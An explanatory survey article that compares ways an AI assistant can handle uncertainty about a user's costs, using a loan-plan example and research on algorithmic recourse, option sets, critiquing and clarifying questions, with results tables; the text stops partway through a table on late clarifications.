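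After a fixed number of questions, many matrices usually remain. ReAP searches for a plan that gets the person approved and has a low worst-case cost across all of them. The plan is a single change in one version and a sequence of steps through real people's records in the other. For a sequence, ReAP gives each step the highest cost that any remaining matrix assigns to it. This is more pessimistic than necessary, since there may be no one person who finds every step that hard. On small problems, though, an exhaustive search without this shortcut found nearly the same plans.

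Only the relative sizes of the numbers in A affect which plan is best, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them at a common maximum. If ReAP asked the user no questions, it could not rule out any matrix under that cap. The worst case would be the matrix that puts every change at the maximum, and a plan's worst-case cost would be its squared distance from the person's current record. Hedging against every possible cost function therefore means using the distance measure that early recourse research applied to everyone.

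That makes distance-based programs a reasonable proxy for hedging without questions. In the table, ReAP asked five questions. The competing single-change method is from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and the competing step-by-step method is FACE, which finds short paths through existing records. Costs are in arbitrary units and can't be compared between the two kinds of plan.

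| Dataset | Single change, distance | Single change, ReAP | Steps, distance | Steps, ReAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German (credit) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Bank | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Student | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Synthetic | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Five answers lowered the cost of step-by-step plans by about a third on the Bank data and a fifth on the German data, but by only 4 to 5% on the other two. Costs varied widely from person to person. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the single-change plans person by person on the three real datasets, ReAP's advantage was statistically clear on German and Bank but not on Student.

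The experiments used ten randomly generated cost matrices instead of real users, and these matrices had exactly the form that ReAP assumes. One test removed this advantage by giving the simulated users a cost function that fitted neither ReAP nor PEAR, the program by De Toni and colleagues that learns from similar choices but keeps probabilities. After ten questions each, ReAP's plans had a cost of 0.81 on lending data, compared with 0.96 for PEAR's, and there was no real difference on income data. ReAP used the centre of its confidence set in this test rather than the worst case, so the result supports its learning method more than its hedging.

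Paths chosen for the worst case were on average only 1 to 5% longer than paths chosen for the centre of the set, though this comparison came after the answers had already narrowed the set.

If someone's answers contradict each other, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no matrix fits them all and the confidence set is empty. Nguyen and colleagues propose allowing a share of the answers to be wrong, but the leading solvers cannot handle the calculation this requires. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) note that regret-based methods in general do not directly account for mistaken answers. If the assistant instead assigns probabilities to the possible cost profiles, a mistaken answer only makes the true profile look less likely, and later answers can correct this.

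### When no plan works for everyone

Hedging also assumes that an acceptable compromise exists. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely parallel problem, uncertainty about how an applicant's circumstances affect one another. In its mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The lowest-cost action under either theory fails if the other is true, but an action that changes both savings and debt works either way and costs slightly more.

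That compromise can disappear as the number of theories grows. In an example they built to show this, with 20 theories and 100 applicants, their program found a plan for all 100 applicants if the plan had to work under 60% of the theories, for 95 if it had to work under 80%, and for only 38 if it had to work under 90%.

Relaxing the requirement gives more people a plan, but the plans can be worse. In a larger simulation with 1,000 applicants, relaxing it raised the number who received a plan from 341 to 436, but the number whose plan would actually have reversed the decision fell from 251 to 184. The share of plans that worked fell from about three quarters to less than half.

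The loan example has the same weakness when some changes are impossible. Plan D includes a small spending cut, which an applicant whose spending is all medical bills cannot make. A mixed plan keeps each burden low by involving more parts of a person's life, so it is more likely to include a change that the person cannot make. Budde and colleagues found in simulations that respecting what each individual cannot change conflicts with finding one plan for everyone. They suggest having people first sort the items in their file into those they can change and those they cannot. An assistant could do this with one short question and then hedge only over costs.

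### Third choice for everybody

Plan D ranks third of four for all three profiles. Time-poor and money-tight applicants, 80% of the total, would be better off with C, and 70% of all applicants would be better off with B. An assistant that always recommended D would avoid disasters, but it would give everyone a plan they would have turned down if they had seen the full list.

D also does worse than asking the user about time, which lowers the expected cost to 2.2, compared with 5.0 for D. D would be the better response only if the burden of answering exceeded 2.8 points or the answers were very unreliable.

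A safe recommendation can also leave the assistant knowing no more than before. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, analyse a service whose users leave as soon as they dislike something. It knows how much each type of user likes each category of content, but not which type a new visitor is. In their example there are two types, equally common:

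| | Type 1 likes it | Type 2 likes it | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category 1 | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Category 2 | 79% | 81% | 80% |

Category 2 looks like the obvious choice, because four visitors in five will like the first item. But if a person likes each item with probability *p* and leaves at the first one they dislike, the expected number of items they like is *p* / (1 − *p*). The averages over a whole visit are then:

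- always category 2: 0.5 × 0.79/0.21 + 0.5 × 0.81/0.19 = 0.5 × 3.76 + 0.5 × 4.26 = 4.01
- always category 1: 0.5 × 0.95/0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10/0.90 = 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 0.11 ≈ 9.6

The category that strongly suits one type yields more than twice as much. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

The service also learns much less from recommending category 2 than category 1. If a visitor likes an item from category 2, the probability that they are type 1 moves from 50% to 0.5 × 0.79 / 0.80 = 49.4%. If they like one from category 1, it rises to 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.525 = 90.5%. Plan D is even less informative than category 2. If people accept or reject a plan according to its cost, those with any of the three profiles will react to D in the same way, and the assistant's probabilities will stay at 50, 30 and 20% however often it recommends D.

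But with the average at 9.6, nearly all type 2 users leave at once, when they would like about four items each if the service played safe. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they lose by leaving. The two rules that agreed about the loan also disagree here. Over a whole visit, worst-case reasoning favours category 2, because the less satisfied type then likes 3.76 items instead of 0.11. Minimax regret favours category 1, because the wrong category deprives type 1 users of about 15 items they would like and type 2 users of about 4, so minimax regret does not always lead to the bland option.

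### When a hedge is the right answer

The service in this example gains from a risky recommendation because it has many later chances to use what it learns. A fitness assistant that proposes a new plan every week is in a similar position. A loan applicant may need advice only once, and a wrong plan is costly, so the assistant gains little by using the first plan as an experiment. Hedging also makes sense when the person has little attention to spare, for example because they are driving or have asked the assistant to just decide.

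High stakes are a reason both to ask and to hedge. An assistant can do both, since even an answer that leaves it unsure which profile is right can help it choose a better compromise. Suppose the applicant will answer only one question and says that risk is not their main concern. That leaves the time-poor and money-tight profiles, and C, refinancing, has a cost of 4 for both. Its largest regret is now 2, compared with 3 for D and 7 for A and B, so C becomes the best hedge.

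If the assistant does recommend D, it should state the assumption behind it. A person will probably object to a 9-point plan, but they may carry out a tolerable 5-point plan without suspecting that a 2-point plan existed. One sentence is enough to explain that the plan spreads the effort because the assistant does not know whether time or money is tighter, and that someone with free evenings could get the loan through extra shifts alone. An applicant with free evenings can then see that D is the wrong plan for them, and everyone else can ignore the remark.

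## The case for offering several different plans

Plan D is a compromise, and the assistant needs a compromise only because it is choosing for the applicant. If it shows two plans and lets the applicant choose, neither has to suit everyone, as long as one of them suits this applicant.

### The expected minimum cost of a set

Yadav and colleagues score an option set by its expected minimum cost. For each cost profile, the assistant takes the cost of the best plan in the set for that profile. It then averages these costs over the profiles:

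*expected minimum cost = sum over profiles of (probability of the profile × cost of the lowest-cost plan in the set for that profile)*

Suppose the assistant offers plans A (extra shifts) and B (hard spending cuts). A time-poor applicant would take B at a cost of 2, a money-tight applicant would take A at a cost of 2, and a risk-averse applicant would take A at a cost of 3. The expected minimum cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. The table gives this figure for all six pairs, with each applicant's choice in brackets.

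| Pair | Time-poor (0.5) | Money-tight (0.3) | Risk-averse (0.2) | Expected minimum cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2 (B) | 2 (A) | 3 (A) | **2.2** |
| B and C | 2 (B) | 4 (C) | 4 (B) | 3.0 |
| A and C | 4 (C) | 2 (A) | 3 (A) | 3.2 |
| B and D | 2 (B) | 5 (D) | 4 (B) | 3.3 |
| A and D | 5 (D) | 2 (A) | 3 (A) | 3.7 |
| C and D | 4 (C) | 4 (C) | 5 (D) | 4.2 |

A and B are the best pair to offer, even though A alone has the highest expected cost of the four plans. A's expected cost is high because its cost to time-poor applicants is 9, but they would choose B if both were offered. A belongs in the pair because it helps the people whom B serves badly.

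An assistant that offered the two plans with the lowest expected costs would miss this. B has the lowest expected cost, at 4.5, and C and D tie for second at 5.0. The expected minimum cost is 3.0 for B with C and 3.3 for B with D. For C with D it is 4.2, barely better than B alone, because adding D to C helps only risk-averse applicants. A plan's expected cost measures how it would do if everyone had to follow it, but people offered several plans can choose a different one.

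Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give a starker example with four laptops. Half the buyers are video editors who care only about processing power, and half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. Two of the laptops are each ideal for one type of buyer and nearly useless to the other, and two are moderate in both respects. Averaged across buyers, each moderate laptop has a value of 0.55, compared with 0.525 for each specialised one. But a shop that offers both specialised laptops gives every buyer a value of 1.0, compared with an average of 0.6 if it offers both moderate ones.

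When there are many plans, checking every set takes too long. A common shortcut is to start with the best single plan and keep adding whichever plan improves the set most. In the loan example, this picks B and then A, which is the best pair. With the laptops, it picks a moderate one first and ends up with a set worth 0.8. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, if buyers choose without error, adding an option to a set never improves it more than adding the same option to a smaller set within it. This limits how much worse the shortcut's set can be than the best one.

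Offering A and B together also does better than D, the hedge, on the measures that favoured hedging. The highest cost for any of the three profiles is 3, compared with 5 for D. The largest regret is 0, compared with 3 for D, because the pair includes every profile's best plan. Hard constraints also affect the pair less. If money-tight applicants cannot cut their spending at all, the pair still comes to 2.2, because those applicants would have taken A anyway.

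Adding C as a third plan would not lower the expected minimum cost, but it could still be useful if the assistant's list of profiles leaves somebody out. For example, an applicant who looks after a relative every evening and spends every spare dollar on medical bills can do neither A nor B, and C, refinancing, may be the only plan left.

### Plans that suit different people

Designers of option sets often try to make the options differ in their features. In algorithmic recourse, they usually offer plans that change different items in a person's file, hoping the person can manage at least one plan. These differences are easy to measure, but they do not necessarily lower the expected minimum cost.

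Suppose the assistant offers A together with a weekend job for a second employer. The weekend job costs a time-poor applicant 8, a money-tight applicant 2 and a risk-averse applicant 3. The two plans change different items in the applicant's file, but both need free time. Their expected minimum cost is 5.2, which is worse than offering B alone. Two plans can also change the same item but suit different people. For example, an applicant could pay off a debt by working evenings or by selling a car.

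Viappiani and Boutilier draw the same distinction for recommender systems. They want each option to rank highly under a different set of likely user preferences, whereas some systems measure diversity by product attributes, ignoring what the user might want.

Work on recourse still often relies on features. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) presents a program that draws varied plans at random from those that would reverse the decision. On standard datasets, its plans were diverse, plausible and feasible. But it measures cost by how far a plan moves the person from their current record and how many features it changes, so it cannot aim one plan at people short of time and another at people short of money.

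In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) look for a small collection of language models that will serve users who weigh goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness differently. For any set of weights, at least one model in the collection should be nearly as good as a model trained for exactly those weights.

Kim and colleagues suggest using such a collection as a menu for people who cannot state their weights. Even if someone considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 may not behave as they intended. In experiments, their collections generally came closer to the ideal than collections of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. However, the guaranteed upper limit on a collection's size rises steeply with the number of goals. Covering people who weigh many kinds of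 cost differently could likewise take more plans than a user would want to read.

### Building a set without knowing the person's costs

Yadav and colleagues built a program, COLS, that searches for sets with a low expected minimum cost. It draws 1,000 plausible cost functions at random. For each one, it randomly picks the items an imaginary person is willing to change and treats changing anything else as impossible. It then divides a total preference of 1 among those items, and a higher preference makes an item less costly to change.

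COLS measures the size of each change by how many percentiles the person would move in the population and by how many steps the change takes. For example, going from high school to a bachelor's degree and then a master's takes two steps. Each imaginary person weights the two measures differently.

The search starts with ten random variations on the person's current record. In each round, COLS changes two items in each of the ten to produce new candidates. It then calculates how much replacing each plan in the set with each candidate would lower the expected minimum cost. It makes only the swaps that help, so the set never gets worse. A variant, P-COLS, runs several searches from different starting points and keeps the best result.

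The main test used simulated users, each with a hidden cost function. A user counted as satisfied if the best plan in their set had a total cost below 1, the cost of the hardest possible single change. Every program offered ten plans. Adult is the income dataset that De Toni and colleagues also used. The COMPAS dataset contains criminal histories, and the model predicts who will reoffend.

| Program | What it looks for | Satisfied, Adult | Satisfied, COMPAS |
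| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-COLS | Low expected minimum cost, several searches | 75.8% | 83.7% |
| COLS | Low expected minimum cost | 72.6% | 82.2% |
| Actionable Recourse (Ustun and colleagues) | Low cost under one shared cost function | 49.9% | 65.8% |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | Paths through existing records | 25.3% | 12.2% |
| FACE, fixed distance | Paths through existing records | 15.2% | 12.2% |
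| Random search | Any plan that works | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| DICE | Small changes and diverse features | 2.5% | 0.4% |

P-COLS satisfied 26 percentage points more users than its strongest competitor on Adult and 18 points more on COMPAS. On Adult, it satisfied 77% of men and 77% of women, while the program by Ustun and colleagues satisfied 47% of men and 54% of women.

DICE, the only program that aimed for diverse features, did worst on both datasets. Yadav and colleagues ran the same basic search with different goals to see how much the goal mattered. The search satisfied 49.8% of users when it minimised expected minimum cost, about 10% when it kept the changes small or few, and 0.0% when it maximised feature diversity. With expected minimum cost as the goal, replacing the basic search with COLS's method of swapping plans raised the share of satisfied users from 49.8% to 68.8%.

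The sets built for feature diversity left 92% of users without any plan they could carry out. On average, these plans changed nearly two thirds of the items in a person's record, and in this simulation a plan is impossible if it includes even one item the person will not change. The high failure rate is therefore partly due to how Yadav and colleagues modelled constraints. But real people also have things they cannot change, and mixed plans such as D can fail for the same reason.

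### How far the simulated results carry over

The main test gave COLS an advantage. Yadav and colleagues drew the users' hidden cost functions from the same random procedure that COLS used to build its sets, so only COLS had the right prior.

They then removed part of this advantage. In one test, COLS assumed that all users measured cost in percentiles when they actually counted steps, or the reverse, and it still satisfied nearly as many users. In another, the users' preferences about what to change differed from those COLS had sampled. At the largest difference tested, the share of users satisfied fell by only about 3 percentage points.

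These tests still kept much of COLS's model of people. A plan's cost was the sum of the costs of its changes, without the interactions that ReAP allows. The standard for satisfaction was also generous. In one published example, going from 32 to 70 working hours a week had a cost of 0.695 for a 45-year-old woman, low enough to count as satisfactory. For a 24-year-old man, the lowest-cost plan was to record a capital loss, because his randomly drawn preferences ranked that change far above any other.

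Yadav and colleagues also ran a small test in which three undergraduate research assistants played 100 users from the Adult data. They read each user's record and preferences and compared the advice from COLS with that from the program by Ustun and colleagues, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred COLS for 57% of the users and the other program for 25%, and had no preference for 18%. They considered 60% of COLS's advice reasonable, compared with 33% of the other program's. However, the assistants were working from other people's preferences, and none of them had to carry out a plan.

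When Yadav and colleagues varied the number of plans offered from 1 to 30, the share of simulated users satisfied kept rising, but about three plans were enough for most of the benefit. The best number for real people could be lower than the simulation suggests, because reading and comparing many plans takes them effort that simulated users don't need, and they may choose worse or give up when there are too many.

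### Why the best set is also the best question

If an applicant picks plan B over plan A, the assistant learns that they are time-poor, because B is the better of the two only for that profile. Offering several plans is therefore also a way to ask about the user's preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set of that size to use as a choice question. Under those conditions, the assistant doesn't need to include plans that nobody wants to learn more from the user's choice.

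They compare two quantities. The expected utility of selection is how much a person benefits, on average, from the option they pick. If people always pick the plan with the lowest cost to them, maximising this is the same as minimising expected minimum cost. The expected posterior utility is how much the person benefits, on average, if the assistant uses their choice only as information and then recommends the best plan it knows of, which may be one it didn't show. In terms of cost, this is the expected cost after the answer, as in the calculations for clarifying questions.

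The proof replaces each option with the plan that is best for the people who pick it. Suppose the assistant starts by offering B and C, which have an expected minimum cost of 3.0. Time-poor and risk-averse applicants pick B, which is already the best single plan for that group. Only money-tight applicants pick C, and A would suit them better. If the assistant treats the choice as a question and gives A to those who pick C, the cost is 2 for time-poor applicants, 4 for risk-averse applicants and 2 for money-tight applicants, for an average of 2.4.

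The replacement step swaps C for A. The resulting pair, A and B, has an expected minimum cost of 2.2, which is even lower than 2.4. The difference comes from risk-averse applicants, who can now pick A at a cost of 3 instead of being assigned B at a cost of 4. The same reasoning works for any choice question. Instead of assigning each person a plan based on their answer, the assistant can show everyone all of those plans, and each person can then take the one they would have received or a better one.

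| Pair shown | Expected minimum cost | Expected cost after the answer | Pair after replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2.2 | 2.2 | A and B |
| A and C | 3.2 | 2.2 | A and B |
| A and D | 3.7 | 2.2 | A and B |
| B and C | 3.0 | 2.4 | A and B |
| B and D | 3.3 | 2.4 | A and B |
| C and D | 4.2 | 3.8 | A and C |

So no pair can be a better question than A and B. If some pair led to an expected cost of 2.0 after the answer, replacing its options would produce a pair with an expected minimum cost of 2.0 or less, and A and B would not have been the best set. The reverse does not hold, because A and D are as informative as A and B but are a much worse pair to choose from.

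Replacement leaves A and B unchanged, so the assistant would still recommend whichever plan the applicant picks after seeing the choice, and the applicant can stop after choosing. With a less suitable pair, such as A and D, the assistant would still have to propose B to anyone who picked D. PEAR, which learns from choices between plans, relies on this link between good options and good questions.

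Offering A and B has the same expected cost as asking the yes-or-no question about time, 2.2, because a "yes" to that question leads to B and a "no" leads to A. One advantage of offering both plans is that an applicant who leaves without replying has at least seen two usable plans. Viappiani and Boutilier make a similar point about shoppers, who can end the conversation at any moment.

The theorem also makes good questions quicker to find. Viappiani and Boutilier report that, on a dataset of 506 options, exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best set. Repeating the replacement step from a starting set until nothing changed took 0.05 seconds, but it does not always find the best set. In simulations with 187 rental listings and users who made no mistakes, pairs chosen by the add-one-at-a-time shortcut led to the user's ideal home after roughly 10 to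 15 choices.

### Mistakes, longer conversations and open questions

The theorem is exact if people always pick the option that is best for them. It also holds if they pick each wrong option with the same small probability, however bad it would be for them. Mistakes still make the outcome worse, just as wrong answers to the question about time do.

A more realistic assumption is that people make more mistakes when options are close in value. The best set of options to offer is then only nearly the best question to ask, but the loss from mistakes is limited because large differences are easy to see and small ones matter little. Viappiani and Boutilier give the example of a fairly error-prone person choosing between options valued from 0 to 1. When the options are worth 1 and 0, this person chooses correctly 95% of the time, and the average loss is 0.047. When they are worth 1 and 0.99, the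 choice is almost a coin toss, but the average loss is only 0.005. The average loss is higher, at 0.089, for a medium gap such as that between 0.66 and 0.33.

When users make even more errors, the best set of options to offer can differ from the best set to ask about. In one example with five options, the best pair to offer had a value of 0.555, hardly better than the 0.550 of the best single recommendation. Using a different pair only as a question raised the value to 0.570, but users who simply took their pick from that pair would have averaged 0.502.

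Viappiani and Boutilier fix the size of the set in advance, so the theorem does not show whether an assistant should offer two plans or six. Adding a plan can only help if people never make mistakes when choosing, but a poor plan can hurt if someone may pick it by mistake. In the rental simulation with error-prone users, sets built one option at a time were most valuable with eight options and slowly lost value as more were added.

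The theorem also applies only to the next choice. An applicant who is willing to make five choices might end up with a better plan if the first were between less attractive options. The theorem does not cover open-ended questions either. An applicant asked what would make a plan hard for them might mention a back injury that fits none of the assistant's profiles, and no choice between A and B would reveal that. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that such replies are difficult to model mathematically.

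### Do language models write plans that really differ?

The loan example starts with four distinct plans. In practice, a language model usually has to write the plans itself, and models tend to repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in similarity, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

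Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so combining several models would not solve the problem. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Jiang and colleagues also found that models predicted people's ratings less accurately when people disagreed about an answer. So an assistant that used a model's ratings to narrow down its plans could discard a plan that a minority of people would have loved.

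These figures probably exaggerate the problem for sets of options. Jiang and colleagues collected each answer separately, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. Two answers to the same request will also be similar in topic, so two loan plans could get a high similarity score and still suit different people.

Models seem able to produce more variety than they usually do. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. Poems on common topics and in common forms were repetitive, but unusual requests produced variety close to that of human poets. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the sameness to training that rewards a narrow set of preferred responses.

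Developers can make answers more varied by intervening in the model itself. *PRISM* (2026) trains a control signal that leads a model to give different valid answers to the same prompt. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some of a model's layers to their state from earlier in training, which increased variety while keeping most answers correct. The gains can be small. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), two methods of steering a model towards more varied ideas reduced repetition by only 2 to 7% in answers of a sentence or more.

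The simplest remedy is to ask for all the options in one response, so that the model has its earlier suggestions in context when it generates the next. A more elaborate technique, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several responses with a probability for each. The two performed about equally well when *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared them on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o gave 93% of the correct answers when asked simply to list them all and 87% with verbalized sampling. A smaller Llama model gave 92% and 94%, respectively.

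A request for different plans does not specify how they should differ. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* defines diversity relative to what matters in the setting. For plans, that includes what they demand of the person. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) required two distinct plans for each test question and asked models to vary the plans' specificity, number of steps and strategy. Of these, changing the strategy is most likely to produce a plan that suits someone else, since splitting an expensive plan into twelve steps instead of five does not make it affordable for an applicant with no money to spare.

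A more direct method is to tell the model who each option is for. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared several ways of generating statements on a topic and found that giving the model a different persona for each statement produced a more interesting spread than just asking for diverse statements. For the loan, the assistant could ask the model for one plan for someone with no free time, another for someone with no spare money and a third for someone who cannot take a financial risk.

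The assistant should choose these profiles explicitly rather than ask the model to imagine a random applicant each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a model that answered 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs when it should have varied its choice of digit. A model told that half of all applicants are short of time could similarly write every plan for that half.

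Writing one plan per profile does not guarantee a good set, because a plan labelled suitable for busy people may still take up every evening. The assistant can estimate how burdensome each plan would be for each profile, remove any plan that would not get the loan approved, and keep the two or three that together give the lowest expected burden if each user picks the plan that is easiest for them. The tests of language models described here used poems, metaphors, factual lists and statements of opinion, so they do not show how well this would work for plans.

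*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember how their users like to interact, treats the number of options as a personal preference. Some users want exactly one recommendation with no mention of alternatives, and others want at least two options with their trade-offs explained. For those who want a choice, the assistant can keep the comparison short by saying whom each plan suits. It need only tell the loan applicant that extra shifts suit someone with free evenings and that spending cuts suit someone with little time but some room in their budget.

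## The case for proposing first and learning from corrections

An applicant shown both extra shifts and spending cuts has to read and compare the two, even if spending cuts were the assistant's best guess and would have suited the applicant well. A clarifying question takes up the time of everyone who answers it, including people whose plan it does not change. The assistant could avoid both burdens by proposing plan B at once and revising it only for people who object.

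The main argument for proposing first is that people find it easier to react to a concrete plan than to answer abstract questions. Someone who has never considered how much free time they would give up for money may still know immediately that they cannot cut their grocery bill any further.

### "I like this but cheaper"

Recommender-systems researchers call this kind of reaction a critique. *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1997) described programs in which users explore a large collection by critiquing examples already retrieved. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives "I like this but cheaper" as a typical critique. A simple program responds with the item that satisfies the critique and is most similar to the current one.

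Viappiani and colleagues argue that many users start without settled preferences and construct them as they learn what is available. Questions can lead these users to give misleading answers. In one example, a student wants a cheap, unfurnished home within ten minutes of her university and does not mind what type it is. If the program makes her choose between a room, a studio and an apartment, she may say "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The program then steers her away from the unfurnished studio that would suit her best. Similarly, if an assistant asks a loan applicant whether they would rather earn more or spend less, they may say "earn more" only because they assume lenders care most about income.

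The housing example also shows why a program needs to keep a record of earlier critiques. Without one, the program first shows the student a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, and she asks for something unfurnished. It finds an apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes from the university. She says that is too far, so it finds one for 800 francs, 7 minutes away. When she asks for something cheaper, it returns to the 600-franc apartment she already rejected. A program that applies all her critiques together finds the studio, which costs 600 francs and is 5 minutes away, as soon as she mentions the distance.

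Users can only critique what they notice. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only standard 3-kilogram machines and never think to mention weight. Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, options chosen to appeal to users with a preference they have not yet stated. In their test, 40 people each used the system with and without suggestions. A decision counted as accurate if the person kept to it after reviewing every option. Suggestions increased accuracy by up to 78% for about the same effort.

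Other user studies compared ways of collecting critiques. *Evaluating Critiquing-based Recommender Agents* (Chen and Pu, 2006) found that people made better decisions with less mental effort when they wrote their own critiques than when they picked from critiques the system proposed. In a later study, *Interaction Design Guidelines on Critiquing-based Recommender Systems*, people decided more accurately when they could critique any of several items rather than only one, especially in the first round. Their confidence rose most when they could both write their own critiques and pick from the system's.

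These studies mainly compared one form of critiquing with another, so they are weak evidence that critiquing beats asking questions. Shopping also suits critiquing, because a buyer can look over every laptop before choosing.

### When a correction costs less than a question

Suppose the assistant proposes B, cutting spending hard, to everyone. The time-poor half accept it, at a cost of 2. Everyone else objects, which costs them *c* points of effort, and the assistant switches them to A, extra shifts. A has a cost of 2 for money-tight applicants and 3 for risk-averse ones, so the expected total is:

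*0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (2 + c) + 0.2 × (3 + c) = 2.2 + 0.5c*

If the assistant first asks everyone whether time is their tightest constraint, the plans also have an expected cost of 2.2, but every applicant has to answer the question, which adds a burden of *q* and brings the total to 2.2 + *q*. Proposing first is therefore better when *c* is less than 2*q*, that is, when a correction is less than twice as much trouble as an answer.

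The factor of two arises because half of the applicants have to correct the plan. If 90% were time-poor, only 10% would need to, and proposing first would be better even if a correction were nine times as much trouble as an answer. The case for proposing first is therefore stronger when the assistant is more confident in its guess.

This calculation assumes that everyone who would be better off with another plan says so. A risk-averse applicant may not, because B has a cost of 4 for them, which is tolerable, and they have never heard of A. If all the risk-averse applicants settle for B, the expected total becomes:

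*0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × (2 + c) + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 + 0.3c*

If answering a question takes away 0.1 points, asking first now wins by 2.3 to 2.4, even if corrections take away none. A risk-averse applicant would save only 1 point by switching to A, so they are right to settle for B if objecting would lose them more than that. But they can make this comparison only if they know that A exists.

Money-tight applicants who settle lose much more, 7 points each. This gives them more reason to object, but some may assume that the assistant knows best or that no other plan would get the loan. If one in ten of them went ahead with B, the expected loss from the plans would rise by 0.3 × 0.1 × 7 = 0.21, about as much as if every risk-averse applicant settled.

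An assistant that relies on corrections should therefore start with a plan that users will clearly dislike if it was made for the wrong profile. That rules out plan D, the mix of small steps, because people with any of the three profiles might accept it.

### How REVOIR values a correction

REVOIR, the method that uses a language model to estimate whether a question is worth asking, can make the same comparison in conversation. If the user is able to reply to a bad answer, it calculates:

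*value of answering now = expected score of the answer + chance of a correction × (expected score after the correction − cost of the correction)*

REVOIR estimates the score after a correction by simulating the user's reply, as it does for questions. Simulating how often users would object takes too much computation, so REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of its most likely guess. In the loan example, the most likely profile, time-poor, has a probability of 0.5, so the estimated chance of a correction is also 0.5. This is correct if everyone who is not time-poor objects, but too high if the risk-averse applicants accept the plan anyway.

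Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In one version, the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, while in the other the simulated user could reject an answer and clarify what they meant in one sentence. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The word limit is how much the user would read and write per message before it counted as a burden in REVOIR.

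| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Correctness | Questions + corrections, when allowed | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, lowest word limit | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 + 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
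| Ask until fairly sure | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions and its final answers were slightly better. Extra questions then added almost nothing to correctness, which stayed between 0.562 and 0.569 across all the word limits, while REVOIR asked between 1.0 and 2.7 questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that asking often has no benefit over answering at once and being corrected. The effect on total exchanges depended on the word limit. At the highest limit, questions and corrections together fell from 5.6 to 3.9, but at the lowest they rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

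The test made corrections look attractive in two ways. The simulated user had a definite meaning in mind and did not accept answers that it judged to have missed that meaning. Wrong answers also did no damage. REVOIR can penalize wrong actions, but this test penalized only messages over the word limit. A person who reads the name of the wrong actor loses only a few seconds.

### Corrections that arrive after the work has begun

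A correction is most useful before anyone has acted on the plan. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly missing information loses its value once an AI agent has started a long task. In one example, an agent takes 30 actions to build a table by calendar quarter before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters.

The study used 84 tasks, each with something missing from the instructions, such as the goal, the source of the data or a rule the agent had to follow. The agents could not ask for the missing information. Instead, a scripted user message supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the model typically took with full instructions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on software tools, office tasks and code repair, and DeepSeek V3.2 on software tools only. There were more than 6,000 runs. The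 table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Given at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, software tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, software tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
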